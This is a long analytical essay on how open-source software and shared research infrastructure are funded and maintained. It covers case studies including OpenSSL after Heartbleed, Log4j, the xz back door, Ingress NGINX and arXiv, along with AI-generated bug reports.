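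One stronger objection to career signalling as a motive is that most projects have no audience. Four-fifths of those on SourceForge had at most two developers, and a program that nobody downloads won't impress an employer. Jürgen Bitzer and colleagues argued that signalling therefore can't explain why people start small projects. Schwarz and Takhteyev note that young novelists also need to prove their talent to publishers, yet this hasn't led to large numbers of free novels. Career signalling probably explains some of the work on famous projects but little of the work on others.

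Signalling can even produce too much of a public good. In *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods*, Sacks (2021) shows that this can happen when contributors care about their share of a project rather than the amount they add. Each adds more to stay ahead of the others, who do the same, so no one gains an advantage. If users also have to spend time learning every new feature, the program can become more complicated than they would like.

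### What developers say

Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf asked SourceForge developers for their main reasons for contributing. Respondents could give more than one.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The work is intellectually stimulating | 44.9% |
| To improve programming skills | 41.3% |
| Needed the code for work | 33.8% |
| Code should be open | 33.1% |
| Needed the code outside work | 29.7% |
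| Obligation to repay the community | 28.6% |
| To beat proprietary software | 11.3% |

When Lakhani and Wolf grouped the respondents by main motive, no group was larger than 29%. People who needed the software, at work or at home, made up about half. So Johnson's model accounts for at least a large minority of motives, and enjoyment accounts for much of the rest.

More than 90% of the embedded Linux developers in Henkel and Tins's survey said they wanted to give code back to the community. The figure was just as high among employees of hardware companies as among academics, so these answers may partly reflect good manners. Testing whether a stated motive predicts how much work people do is more informative, but the studies disagree. Lakhani and Wolf found that a sense of creativity predicted weekly hours better than any other factor, with three times the effect of reputation. Jeffrey Roberts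 and colleagues found that pay and rank predicted how much code Apache's contributors wrote, while enjoyment and similar motives did not. Apache was a mature project that businesses relied on, which may be why its contributors behaved more like employees.

These surveys are more than twenty years old. Marco Gerosa and colleagues repeated parts of them in 2021 with 242 contributors. Experienced developers had moved towards altruism, while newcomers more often mentioned careers, fun and learning. This pattern is consistent with people joining for private benefits and staying out of attachment, though the survey would have missed those who never became attached and left.

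Enjoyment has an advantage over other motives because free riders don't spoil it. A programmer who likes solving a problem has no reason to wait for somebody else to solve it, though enjoyment also gives her no reason to choose the problem that matters most to users.

### Companies that sell something else

Like the drug companies that paid for free gene data, companies that contribute to open source usually earn their money from another product. IBM, which reputedly spent $1 billion on open-source projects in 2001, sold computers and services. Red Hat sold support for Linux. Maurer and Scotchmer stress that giving code away works only if the other product is protected from imitation.

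Among the makers of devices with Linux inside, 34.5% of hardware companies released code, compared with 28.6% of software companies. The difference is not large, but it is in the direction the theory predicts. The companies also limited what rivals got from them, among other ways by delaying the release of code, which 35.7% sometimes did, by up to 18 months. The most common reason for sharing was the hope of receiving code in return. Small companies released more of their code than large ones, and Henkel thinks this is because they lacked the resources to develop everything themselves.

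Schwarz and Takhteyev describe protection from the seller as a further gain. Suppose a business buys payroll software without the source code and trains its staff to use it. If the tax rules change, only the seller can update the program, and it can charge a high price because the business has already invested in the software. Large internet companies face this danger in their core systems, where their needs are unusual and the seller may be a competitor. With open code, they can make the changes themselves or hire anyone to make them. This explains why open source dominates operating systems, programming languages and databases but is nearly absent from commercial games, which buyers rarely need to alter. The argument explains why companies use open code better than it explains why they contribute to it, since companies that contribute nothing get the same protection.

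Frank Nagle, an economist at Harvard Business School, looked for a gain that free riders don't get. In "Learning by Contributing" (2018), he matched companies' contributions to Linux with data on their use of open-source software and their productivity. Companies that contributed got up to twice as much productive value from using the software as companies that only used it. Nagle's explanation is close to Cohen and Levinthal's absorptive capacity. Employees who contribute are corrected by the people who know the code best, and they bring that knowledge back to work. Companies that contribute may also already be better run or have better engineers, and statistical controls can't entirely rule that out. If Nagle is right, paying a developer to work on a shared library is partly a training expense, and free riding saves a company less than it appears to.

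### How many are volunteers?

Even early surveys found that many open-source contributors were paid. Ghosh and colleagues reported that 54% of their respondents were paid for open-source work, and Lakhani and Wolf found that 55% of theirs contributed during working hours. Paid contributors averaged 10.3 hours a week, compared with 5.7 for volunteers. If half the contributors were paid, the paid half would have supplied 64% of the hours.

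Linux has moved further toward paid development. By one 2007 estimate, employees of five companies made 32% of the changes in a release of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports the project, later reported that developers known to be unpaid made 14.6% of kernel changes in its 2012 count and 8.2% in its 2017 count. More than 80% came from developers paid by their employers to do the work. The foundation could not identify who, if anyone, employed the developers who made the rest. These counts treat a one-line correction and a large new feature as one change each, so they measure activity better than effort.

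Surveys of maintainers give very different results. In 2024 Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, asked more than 400 maintainers which description fitted them best. About 60% chose unpaid hobbyist, and most of those would have liked to be paid. Tidelift's business depended on maintainers' lack of pay being a problem, and those who felt underpaid may have been keener to answer. The wording also leaves some cases unclear, since a maintainer whose employer lets her fix faults on Friday afternoons could reasonably call herself paid or unpaid.

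A 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers received responses from nearly 1,200 open-source contributors. About half said their employers paid them to contribute. Even so, the reasons respondents ranked highest were needing a feature or fix, enjoying learning, and wanting creative work, while money ranked near the bottom.

The results are compatible because they come from counting different things. Counting changes to Linux gives the impression that companies pay for open source, because Linux has thousands of contributors and many companies depend on it directly. A typical library has only one or two maintainers, and the companies that use it may not know its name, so a count of maintainers makes open source look unfunded. Volunteers are rare among the top contributors to Linux but common almost everywhere else, including in some small libraries that large companies rely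 on. When such a library has a security fault, or its one maintainer burns out, those companies have no employee who can repair or maintain it.

Work is also unevenly divided within projects, and most users contribute nothing. Lerner and Tirole cite a study of 3,149 projects in which the most active tenth of contributors wrote 72% of the code, while more than three-quarters contributed only once.

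### What the software is worth

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of widely used open-source software in a 2024 working paper. They used scans of companies' internal code and of public websites to identify the software companies run. For each package, they counted the lines of code, used a standard engineering formula to estimate the labour needed to rewrite it, and multiplied that labour by programmers' wages.

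Rewriting every open-source package once would cost about $4.15 billion, which is the replacement cost. If open source did not exist and every company that uses a package had to write its own copy, the total would be about $8.8 trillion, or roughly 2,000 times as much. This total is the paper's measure of use value. The gap exists because software is non-rival, meaning that one company's use of a package does not prevent another's. A package that cost $100,000 to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $100,000 to the replacement cost and $200 million to the use value.

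The large figure estimates the duplicated work that companies avoid, not what they would be willing to pay. If a free package disappeared, the two thousand companies using it would not each write a replacement. Some would buy one from a seller who spread the cost over many customers, some would share the work, and others would do without. The estimate drops to $2.6 trillion with wages from a low-wage country and rises to $13.2 trillion with American wages.

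The method also values code by its length, so a long package that companies could easily replace counts for more than a short one that nobody knows how to replace. A funder also can't use a total value, however large, to work out what the next hour of maintenance would be worth, which is what Samuelson's rule requires. The safest conclusion is that sharing this software costs far less than any arrangement in which companies write it separately, and that even quite serious errors in the method would not erase the saving.

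Hoffmann and colleagues also found that 5% of developers created 96% of the use value. They credited developers according to their contributions to each package, so the figure reflects packages' popularity as well as developers' effort. It still suggests that a funder could reach most of the important developers by supporting a few thousand people, if it could identify them in advance.

### Scientific software and academic credit

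Scientists who write software usually draw a salary from a university or a research grant, but they lack career credit for the work. Universities hire and promote people largely for their papers, and a researcher who spends a year improving a shared library may have no paper to show for it.

In a 2011 study, James Howison and James Herbsleb traced the software behind typical publications in high-energy physics, structural biology and microbiology. Academic reputation motivated much of the work, but it did not always encourage people to work together. In 2013 they looked more closely at BLAST, a program that biologists use to search for similar genetic sequences. Outsiders had written many improvements to it. Academic credit was a strong reason to write and publish an improvement, yet improvements made for credit were less likely to end up in the main program than those made for other reasons,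 including money.

Howison and Herbsleb argue that scientists release separate tools because merging code into an existing one hides who wrote it. A biologist who releases her faster version of BLAST under its own name can publish a paper about it and collect citations. If she merges the same code into BLAST, users will cite BLAST. She therefore does better with a separate tool, although users would be better off with a single good one. Commercial programmers have less of this problem because an employer can read a project's history to see who wrote what, which a biology hiring committee is unlikely to do.

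"The Astropy Problem" (2016), by Demitri Muna and colleagues, describes people who merged their work anyway. Astropy is a shared library for astronomers who program in Python. By then most of the field used it, and volunteers had run it for five years with practically no funding and little formal recognition. Its contributors were mostly astronomers whose jobs depended on other work. Muna and colleagues were members of the community making a complaint, but few astronomers would have disputed the facts.

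Some of this has changed. The *Journal of Open Source Software*, which started the same year, publishes short papers about research software after reviewers have examined the code, so authors have something others can cite. Since 2021 GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, has displayed citation instructions for projects that supply them. Astropy has received grants from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and NASA. Universities have also begun to employ research software engineers, whose job is to write and maintain code.

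A software paper benefits the person who creates a tool more than the one who maintains it. Its authors are usually the people who had contributed by the time it was published, so the work of someone who takes over five years later may earn citations for them and not for her. Large projects can publish a new paper every few years with a longer list of authors, as Astropy has done. Small libraries rarely do this, so a paid post probably does more for their upkeep than a citation.

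## Why does upkeep fail while use grows?

Upkeep fails when new users add work faster than they add people to do it. An extra copy of a program adds no work by itself, but the person who downloads it may ask a question, report a fault or propose a change, and somebody has to read each of these. Maintainers also train newcomers and respond to security problems, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026).

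Suppose that each month one user in a hundred sends in a request that takes half an hour to handle. A thousand users then take up 5 hours a month, and a maintainer with 40 hours to spare can serve 8,000 of them. Beyond that, the backlog grows every month. Some users help, but if one in 10,000 volunteers 10 hours a month, the limit rises only to 10,000 users. If one in 2,000 did so, there would be no limit, because new users would bring as much help as work.

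In real projects, unlike in this sum, many users report the same fault and one repair serves them all, so the work probably grows more slowly than the number of users. But accepting help also takes time. If a maintainer spends two hours checking a stranger's change that he could have written in one, he loses an hour, and he gets it back only if the stranger stays and improves.

### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

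OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a fault in the library that let attackers read passwords and private keys from other people's computers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that the fault exposed an estimated 24% to 55% of the popular websites that used this type of encryption.

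The project's lack of upkeep was visible beforehand. Its list of unresolved reports had grown to almost 1,500, and its code was so hard to read that it put newcomers off. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, which a 2014 essay in ACM Queue estimated would buy roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time for more than half a million lines of code.

Donations were not the project's main income, though. Steve Marquess, who handled its money, explained the finances that April in a post that Zeus News reproduces. The project's foundation sold its developers' time at $250 an hour, and it had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Almost all the contracts paid for something a particular customer wanted, not for reviewing code or preparing releases. For over a decade, the US Department of Defense had also paid substantial sums to certify that part of the library met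 a government standard. Marquess thought this work did nothing for the library's overall quality and took developers away from improving it. Companies and the state were paying for private benefits, while the upkeep that served everybody got whatever time was left.

Marquess says one developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job, while Walden counts no full-time developers. Both could be right, since Henson lived largely on contract work.

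In the week after the news broke, about 200 people sent small donations totaling $9,000. Larger sums came through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund the Linux Foundation started in response. It paid for two full-time developers and a security audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014, the project had grown from two main developers to a team of fifteen.

Walden measured what happened next, using the project's public records up to the end of 2019.

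| | Before Heartbleed | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per month | 46 | 169 |
| Contributors per month | 7 | 21 |
| Automated tests | 42 | 152 |
| Security faults reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–16, then 7 |

The jump in reported faults was a good sign, because the team was mostly removing old ones. Only five of the 91 faults found between 2014 and 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. Walden concludes that a short list of known faults may just mean nobody is looking for them. Most of the improvements lasted until the study ended.

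This is one project with no comparison group, and Walden could interview only one developer. The money also arrived with much public attention, which may have improved the library by itself. However, the timing suggests that paid staff mattered. The big clean-up of the code began in February 2015, ten months after the headlines, when the new team had formed and agreed on its rules.

The extra contributors created more work. Of the 554 people who contributed code after Heartbleed, 331 did so only once. OpenSSL (2026) reports that people with no company behind them made 24.6% of code changes in 2026 but only 3.1% of reviews, while OpenSSL's own two organisations made 78.3% of reviews. One of these, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026), earned all of its 2025 revenue from support contracts. The other, the OpenSSL Foundation (2024), has used gifts from sponsors such as Bloomberg and Microsoft to hire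 more staff.

### Log4j

Log4j keeps a record of what a program does, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 its volunteers accepted a feature from someone outside the team. Eight years later, an engineer at Alibaba reported that attackers could use this feature to take control of a computer. The flaw became public in December 2021, before a fix was generally available.

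Nobody paid the developers directly, according to an old copy of Apache Logging Services' *Log4j Support* page. Ralph Goers, who wrote the first versions of Log4j 2, had a full-time job as a software architect. In *Become a sponsor to Ralph Goers*, he explains that he works on the library in his spare time and typically picks the issues that interest him most.

Unlike OpenSSL, Log4j was in fairly good order. It belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, an established non-profit with clear rules for testing and approving new code. An official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), found that the volunteers had followed a standard process in 2013. They had no security specialist. The board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught the problem, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for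 one.

One US government department alone spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the flaw, more than 16 years of work for one person. Reviewing the feature in 2013 would have taken a tiny fraction of that time, but nobody knew then which feature needed review. The fair comparison is therefore with having experts check every risky change to every widely used library. That would be much more expensive, though probably still cheap if the users shared the bill.

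The repair protected only users who installed the new version of the library. The foundation had no list of users to warn, and many organisations did not know they were running Log4j, because it came inside other products. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It was also surprised to find that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted.

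Goers went from three sponsors to 58, most of them individuals, according to iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation*. Larger support took two years to arrive, when the project announced in December 2023 that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund would support three of its maintainers (Apache Logging Services' *Receiving Support from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2023)).

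### The xz back door

Honest mistakes in OpenSSL and Log4j went unnoticed because too few people were checking the code. An attacker exploited a similar shortage of people to gain access to xz, a library that compresses files. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructs the attack from public emails and code changes.

In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless changes to Lasse Collin, who maintained xz alone. The following spring, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow to accept changes. In May 2022 he apologised and said that his resources were too limited and that something had to change. In June he said that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the critics that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". One critic said he was sorry to hear about Collin's problems and suggested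 that Collin hand over part of the work.

By the end of that month Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of the year Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Tan hid a back door in a new release. It would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux machines. The programmer Andres Freund discovered it in March, before it had spread much beyond test versions of Linux.

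LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that people widely believe the complaining accounts were fakes, created to push Collin into accepting a second maintainer. It adds that such harassment is common in open source, which helps explain why it raised no alarm. Collin had said publicly that he needed help, and as far as the emails show, the attacker provided it more reliably than anyone else.

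For about two years Tan also did real maintenance. Walden suggests that project activity indicates security better than the number of known faults does, but by that measure xz would have looked healthier in 2023 than in 2021. A funder can count releases and replies from outside, but the counts don't show who is doing the work or why. If a company or foundation had hired a second maintainer to help Collin, somebody would at least have had to check who that person was.

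Collin took back control, checked the earlier changes and published clean versions on 29 May 2024. Larabel (2024) reports in *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed* that Sam James joined him as a supporting maintainer. The attack may not have been the only one. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024) report in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* that a JavaScript project's foundation stopped a similar attempt on the project.

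### The retirement of Ingress NGINX

OpenSSL, Log4j and xz all carried on after their crises, but Ingress NGINX did not. It is part of Kubernetes, open-source software that companies use to run programs across many computers, and it directs incoming web traffic to the right program. Its developers wrote it as an example for others to follow, but it became popular because users could adapt it to almost anything.

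Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) reports, citing internal research by the monitoring company Datadog, that about half of the systems built in this way depended on Ingress NGINX. For years, one or two people had developed it in the evenings and at weekends. In 2024 they announced that they would wind it down and build a replacement. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) records that even this announcement brought no new help with either the old software or the replacement, which never became usable.

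In March 2025 security researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Ingress NGINX that let attackers take over a whole installation (Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes project issues warning on Ingress NGINX retirement* (2026)). In November the Kubernetes project gave users four months' notice that it would retire the software, and it did so in March 2026. Existing copies still run, but nobody will fix any faults found later.

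Users had a reason to pay once they knew they would otherwise lose the software, just as drug companies had paid for open gene data when the alternative was to rent it from a competitor. However, a company using the software could also protect itself by switching to one of several other products. Switching took planning and engineers' time, but it worked whatever other companies did, whereas paying a maintainer would have helped only if the money was enough to save the project. Nobody seems to have organised a joint offer.

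By January 2026, the Kubernetes committees said they could no longer maintain the software even if they got more resources. The flexibility that had attracted users had become a security problem, and years of postponed repairs had made it worse. Funding that comes only after a crisis may therefore be too late. OpenSSL's code was also old and tangled in 2014, but a new team managed to clean it up.

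Retiring Ingress NGINX was still better than leaving half of all users with software that only looked maintained. One lesson in CNCF's *Ingress NGINX retirement experience from end users* (2026), published by the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, is that companies should assess sub-projects separately. Kubernetes is a large project with many corporate backers, but its good health was a poor guide to the condition of this sub-project.

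### Package registries

A package registry, such as the Python Package Index, is a website from which programmers' tools automatically fetch open-source packages. Any number of people can use a package without depleting it, but delivering packages takes servers, bandwidth and staff. A single download costs almost nothing, but registries together serve billions, possibly trillions, each month.

In September 2025 eight organisations, most of them foundations that run or support registries, wrote in a joint statement that a few donors and companies bear most of the costs while commercial users create most of the traffic (Eclipse Foundation, *Open infrastructure is not free*, 2025). Many companies rebuild their software automatically, many times a day, and download the same packages each time because they keep no local copy. AI systems that write and test code add to this waste. Some firms use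 the registries to deliver their own paid products. According to the statement, demand is growing exponentially in many cases, while sponsorship grows linearly at best.

The organisations were asking for money, and their statement gives no accounts to check their claims against. They also wrote that there was no crisis yet. But unlike maintainers, registry operators can see who is downloading and can slow down or charge the heaviest users. The organisations propose tiered access, free for individuals and ordinary use, with faster or more reliable service for large customers. The registry would then be a public good for most people and a club good for the biggest companies, while the packages would remain free.

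### How many projects survive?

Famous failures are a poor guide to what usually happens. People studied and funded OpenSSL because much of the internet depended on it. When a small library's only developer loses interest, people are unlikely to rescue the library or write about it.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) took the 500 most popular GitHub projects in each of six programming languages and removed those with unsuitable records, which left 1,932. It then estimated each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. A program identified each file's main authors and counted how many of them it took to cover half of the files. In 57% of projects, the truck factor was one.

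A project counted as abandoned if none of these key developers had changed the code for at least a year of its recorded history. By this measure, 315 projects (16%) had been abandoned. Of these, 128 (41%) later found a new key developer, and one person was enough in 86% of those cases. More than half of the abandonments happened in a project's first two years.

Developers may be more hopeful than these figures justify. In an earlier survey, *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), 27 developers said their project would not be in trouble if its main authors left, and 21 of them explained that others could take over. One pointed out that anybody can start contributing to an open-source project. In the later study, however, nobody had contributed on the necessary scale in 187 of the 315 abandoned projects.

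The measure can overstate or understate abandonment. Some developers who seem to have left are only taking a break. *Myth* (2024), a paper that questions how much the loss of core developers matters, cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break, and those who left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. Some programs counted as abandoned may also have been finished. But Avelino and colleagues studied only projects that were popular at the time of the study, and they excluded any that had less than two years of history or were labeled as unmaintained, so projects that had died early and been forgotten could not appear. The survival rate for ordinary software is therefore probably below 41%.

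The same problem affects advice about how projects can survive. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had rescued projects, and most often these developers had stepped in because they used the software themselves. This doesn't show that a project with committed users is safe, because the 187 projects that found no rescuer were also popular and presumably had users who needed them. The rescuers' main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. Some would-be rescuers of the other projects may have given up because of these obstacles, but a survey of successful rescuers cannot include them.

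Conclusions about why biological databases last depend on which databases a study starts with. In 2015 Teresa Attwood and colleagues checked what had become of 326 databases from a catalogue compiled 18 years earlier. Just over 60% had disappeared, and fewer than a quarter were still active. A researcher who started with the databases online in 2015 would have seen only the survivors, and might have concluded that a shared feature, such as a university host or a research grant, had kept them running, even though many of the defunct databases probably had it too.

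### AI-written changes and fault reports

Writing a fault report used to take some effort, which discouraged people who had nothing to report. AI tools removed most of that effort, but a maintainer still has to check whether each report is true.

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI output and that only about 5% of all reports identified a real security flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours. If a report takes 4 hours of work in total, finding each real flaw took the team about 27 hours of reading at the old rate and 80 at the new one.

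AI may be only part of the explanation. Only about 6% of the reports that Stenberg did not class as AI output described real flaws, so either people sent many more bad reports themselves or he could not recognise all of the AI-written ones. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for security reports. The rewards had given people a reason to send in guesses.

Other projects have restricted code contributions. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, has refused AI-generated contributions since 2025, mainly because their copyright status is unclear. The drawing tool tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close changes proposed by outsiders. This policy protects the maintainers' time but shuts out newcomers who might become maintainers.

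The same tools can also do useful upkeep. In autumn 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the curl team a list of suspected faults he had found with AI-assisted software, and the team made about fifty repairs as a result. AISLE, a company that sells such a system, found all twelve security faults that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. In both cases the software's findings reached the maintainers through a specialist, which probably explains much of why they differed from the reports Stenberg complained about.

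It is less clear whether AI saves maintainers time on their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and they took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR reported in February 2026 that newer tools probably did save time, but it did not trust its new estimates because many developers were no longer willing to do tasks without AI.

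Even accurate fault reports create work, because someone has to fix each fault and release a new version. The FreeBSD Foundation (2026), which supports a free operating system, has received $250,000 for a security engineer whose job includes preparing for AI-generated reports. The foundation is drawing on its reserves to cover this year's core budget.

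## Which ways of paying for a shared good work, and for how long?

The FreeBSD Foundation can't draw on its reserves forever. A better arrangement would raise enough money, pay for upkeep as well as new work, and keep the good open to people who don't pay. Few of the private arrangements in this table do all three.

| Arrangement | Raises enough? | Reaches upkeep? | Keeps the good open? |
|---|---|---|---|
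| Voluntary membership | Only with large grants beside it | Yes | Yes |
| Paid early access | Yes, for one sky survey | Mostly while the survey is running | After a year or two |
| Subscription | Yes, for one specialised database | Yes | Partly |
| Donations and sponsorship | Rarely | Yes, but mainly for visible projects | Yes |
| Endowment | Not yet, for software | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional pledges | For some journals | Only if people pledge again each year | Yes |
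| Matching | While a sponsor pays | If donors choose it | Yes |
| Public fund | More than most private schemes | If its rules say so | Yes |

### Voluntary membership: arXiv

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 and took it with him to Cornell University ten years later. Authors and readers pay nothing. According to Physics Today (2026), monthly submissions grew from about 3,000 in 2001 to more than 30,000 in March 2026. Somebody has to check each new paper, so costs have grown too. Vence, writing in The Scientist, put the projected budget for 2013 at $788,742. In the year to June 2025 arXiv spent about $6.7 million, or somewhere between $20 and $30 for each new paper.

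Universities and laboratories can become members of arXiv, but a physicist can use the site whether or not their institution joins. By September 2013, 174 institutions in 22 countries had pledged to contribute for five years, and the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and basic science, matched up to $300,000 a year of the fees. *Membership* sets out a later fee scale, under which the 100 institutions that submitted the most papers paid $5,000 a year, the next 400 paid $2,500, and the rest paid $1,000. In return they got public thanks, statistics on their own researchers' submissions and the chance to serve in arXiv's governance.

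If all of the top 500 institutions had joined at those rates, they would have paid a total of $1.5 million a year, less than a quarter of what arXiv spent in 2025. So free riding was only part of the problem, because the fees were also too low to cover the costs. arXiv probably couldn't have raised them much, since universities lose so little by leaving. It redesigned the scheme in 2022, which helped. Invest in Open Infrastructure, which keeps a directory of research services, reports that arXiv raised more than twice what it had projected for that year. *Thank you to all our Members, Champions, and All Stars!* (2025) notes that arXiv has since changed its tiers again.

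Most of the money now comes from grants.

| Income, year to June 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $3.67 million | 57% |
| Gifts and membership fees | $1.66 million | 26% |
| Overheads that Cornell covered | $0.82 million | 13% |
| Other | $0.25 million | 4% |

The grants come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and private foundations, and arXiv's published budget doesn't separate them by source. Direct federal money was therefore less than 57% of income, though public universities also paid some of the membership fees.

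Many of the grants paid for rebuilding the site. Simons and NSF gave $10 million in the 2024 financial year to modernise arXiv and make it more accessible. Price (2025), in *Repositories*, reports that Schmidt Sciences and NASA gave another $7 million to finish moving it to cloud servers and explore personalised recommendations. Replacing old code is arguably upkeep that arXiv had put off for years. Even with these grants, arXiv ran a deficit of $297,000 in 2025. Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York, had been covering the deficits, but its dean told *Physics Today* that it could not keep doing so.

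On 1 July 2026 arXiv became an independent non-profit corporation, with Cornell and the Simons Foundation as its founding members for up to five years. The dean hoped this would bring more gifts from Europe and Asia, where some donors had disliked donating to an American university. Science (2026) reports that bioRxiv and medRxiv, the equivalent sites for biology and medicine, had left their parent laboratory the year before for similar reasons.

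In September, Boboris (2026) announced $17.2 million for arXiv from Simons Foundation International, the trading firm XTX Markets and Siegel Family Endowment, to be spent over three to five years. Some of the money will pay for ordinary operations. The full amount works out to between $3.4 million and $5.7 million a year. arXiv's last budget under Cornell was $8.8 million, including $1.9 million of overheads that the university expected to cover. In May, an adviser at the Simons Foundation had said that arXiv had raised enough for its first three years outside Cornell.

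After that, arXiv will need its donors to renew, and they may not. From 2020 to 2025, Siegel Family Endowment and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation also paid for the staff of The Maintainers, a network that promotes maintenance and repair work. When the grants ended, both co-directors stepped back and a steering committee took over a smaller programme (Coelho, 2025, *Concluding the Grant Funded Period*).

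### Paid early access: the Sloan Digital Sky Survey

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey first mapped the sky from a telescope in New Mexico and later added one in Chile. According to Science Philanthropy Alliance's *A Science Philanthropy Success Story*, the Sloan Foundation has paid 20% to 25% of the cost of each phase since 1992, and university members have paid most of the rest. By 2017 there were more than 54 partners, and a university typically contributed $1 million over five years. Members can use the data before anyone else, help design the survey, and have a say in running it.

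That is $200,000 a year, forty times what arXiv charged its heaviest users. The survey is unlikely to be worth forty times as much to a university, because arXiv serves its mathematicians and computer scientists as well as its astronomers. But a university that doesn't pay for the survey has to wait for the data, and astronomers compete to publish first. The survey's team puts the cost at about $10,000 a year for each participant, which a department can weigh against its other research spending.

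As with the Webb telescope, the data are a club good during the waiting period and a public good afterwards. The Alliance says the wait is one year. For the fifth phase, *SDSS-V* (2017) set a two-year wait and a price of $1.15 million for full membership. *The Seventeenth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Surveys* (2021) made all the data from the fourth phase public. The Alliance credits outsiders with 80% of the more than 7,800 papers that had used the data by 2017. A temporary restriction was enough to keep members paying, and most of the scientific benefit still went to everyone.

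The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had public money from early on. Its *Credits* for the first two phases list the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA, the US Department of Energy and public bodies in Japan and England. A $4 million NSF grant from 2001 to 2006 paid for salaries, maintenance and getting the data to users. NSF also paid for the SciServer platform, through which astronomers now analyse the survey's data, according to *Sloan Digital Sky Survey-V* (2025). Under the Astrophysical Research Consortium's *Indirect Cost Policy*, member universities charged no overheads when they built instruments or wrote software for the survey, and so absorbed those costs themselves.

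The survey has lasted because it keeps changing. Each phase runs for about five years with new questions and often new instruments, which gives members a new reason to pay. When other projects were about to surpass its imaging, the survey switched entirely to measuring spectra. But maintaining the old data, now an archive of more than a petabyte, depends partly on demand for new surveys. If the surveys stopped, members would have no early access to buy, and the archive would need another source of money.

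The Alliance reports that naming the survey after Sloan, its main donor, has also made other philanthropists harder to recruit. Lick's name on one observatory encouraged Yerkes to pay for another, but a donor who wants recognition has little reason to contribute to a project named after somebody else.

### Subscription: The Arabidopsis Information Resource

The Arabidopsis Information Resource, or TAIR, is a database about a small weed that plant biologists use much as medical researchers use mice. Its curators read new papers and record what each gene does. NSF funded TAIR from 1999, then gradually reduced the grant and ended it in 2013. The staff set up a non-profit company, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging universities and companies for access.

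TAIR therefore offers a rare before-and-after comparison, because the same database, with much the same staff, went from being a public good to mostly a club good. Leonore Reiser and colleagues, who worked on it, reported in 2016 that subscriptions covered its costs within a year. To keep access as wide as possible, TAIR lets people without a subscription view a limited number of pages each month, and Phoenix releases the data to everyone after a year. In 2024 Reiser and colleagues wrote that subscriptions had supported the work for a decade. They also described the first major overhaul of the site's infrastructure since 2011, so a steady income had kept the curators at work but had not quickly paid for modernisation.

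Subscriptions suit the upkeep of this database unusually well. Biologists pay for this year's curation, and last year's data are a poor substitute if a new paper has just explained the gene they are studying. University libraries are also used to paying for journals, so Phoenix had customers with a budget. An openly licensed code library would be harder to sell by subscription, because any subscriber could pass on the new version.

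The loss to people who stopped using TAIR is harder to measure. The accounts don't include researchers who reach the monthly limit and give up, and researchers at institutions that can't afford a subscription are the most likely to do so. Comparing visits before and after 2013 wouldn't measure the loss either, because as NSF was ending TAIR's grant, it paid for Araport, a new free site that covered some of the same ground. By 2020 Araport's grant had also ended, and a group at the University of Toronto had taken over parts of the site. TAIR, which charged its users, outlasted both temporary grants.

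### Donations and pooled grants

Donations leave software completely open and are easy to collect, but they seldom amount to a salary. In 2020 Cassandra Overney and colleagues found 25,885 projects on GitHub that asked for donations. Many sought the money for engineering, but the researchers found no clear evidence that receiving it changed how active a project was.

GitHub Sponsors, which began in 2019, lets people pay individual developers through the site where they already work. Xunhui Zhang and colleagues found 22,515 sponsorships among 8,028 maintainers who had signed up, fewer than three each on average. A few maintainers had many sponsorships, and most got less than they had hoped. Sponsorship was followed by a small rise in activity that soon faded. Naomichi Shimada and colleagues found that developers were more likely to receive money if someone in their community was already giving,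 as conditional cooperation would predict.

Annamaria Conti and colleagues followed about 100,000 GitHub users and found that developers who joined GitHub's sponsorship scheme became more productive. Once they received a sponsorship, however small, they started fewer new projects but wrote as much code as before. This might help people who depend on an existing library, since a developer who starts fewer projects may have more time for the old ones. However, sponsored developers also did less of the work that helps other contributors, which is part of upkeep too.

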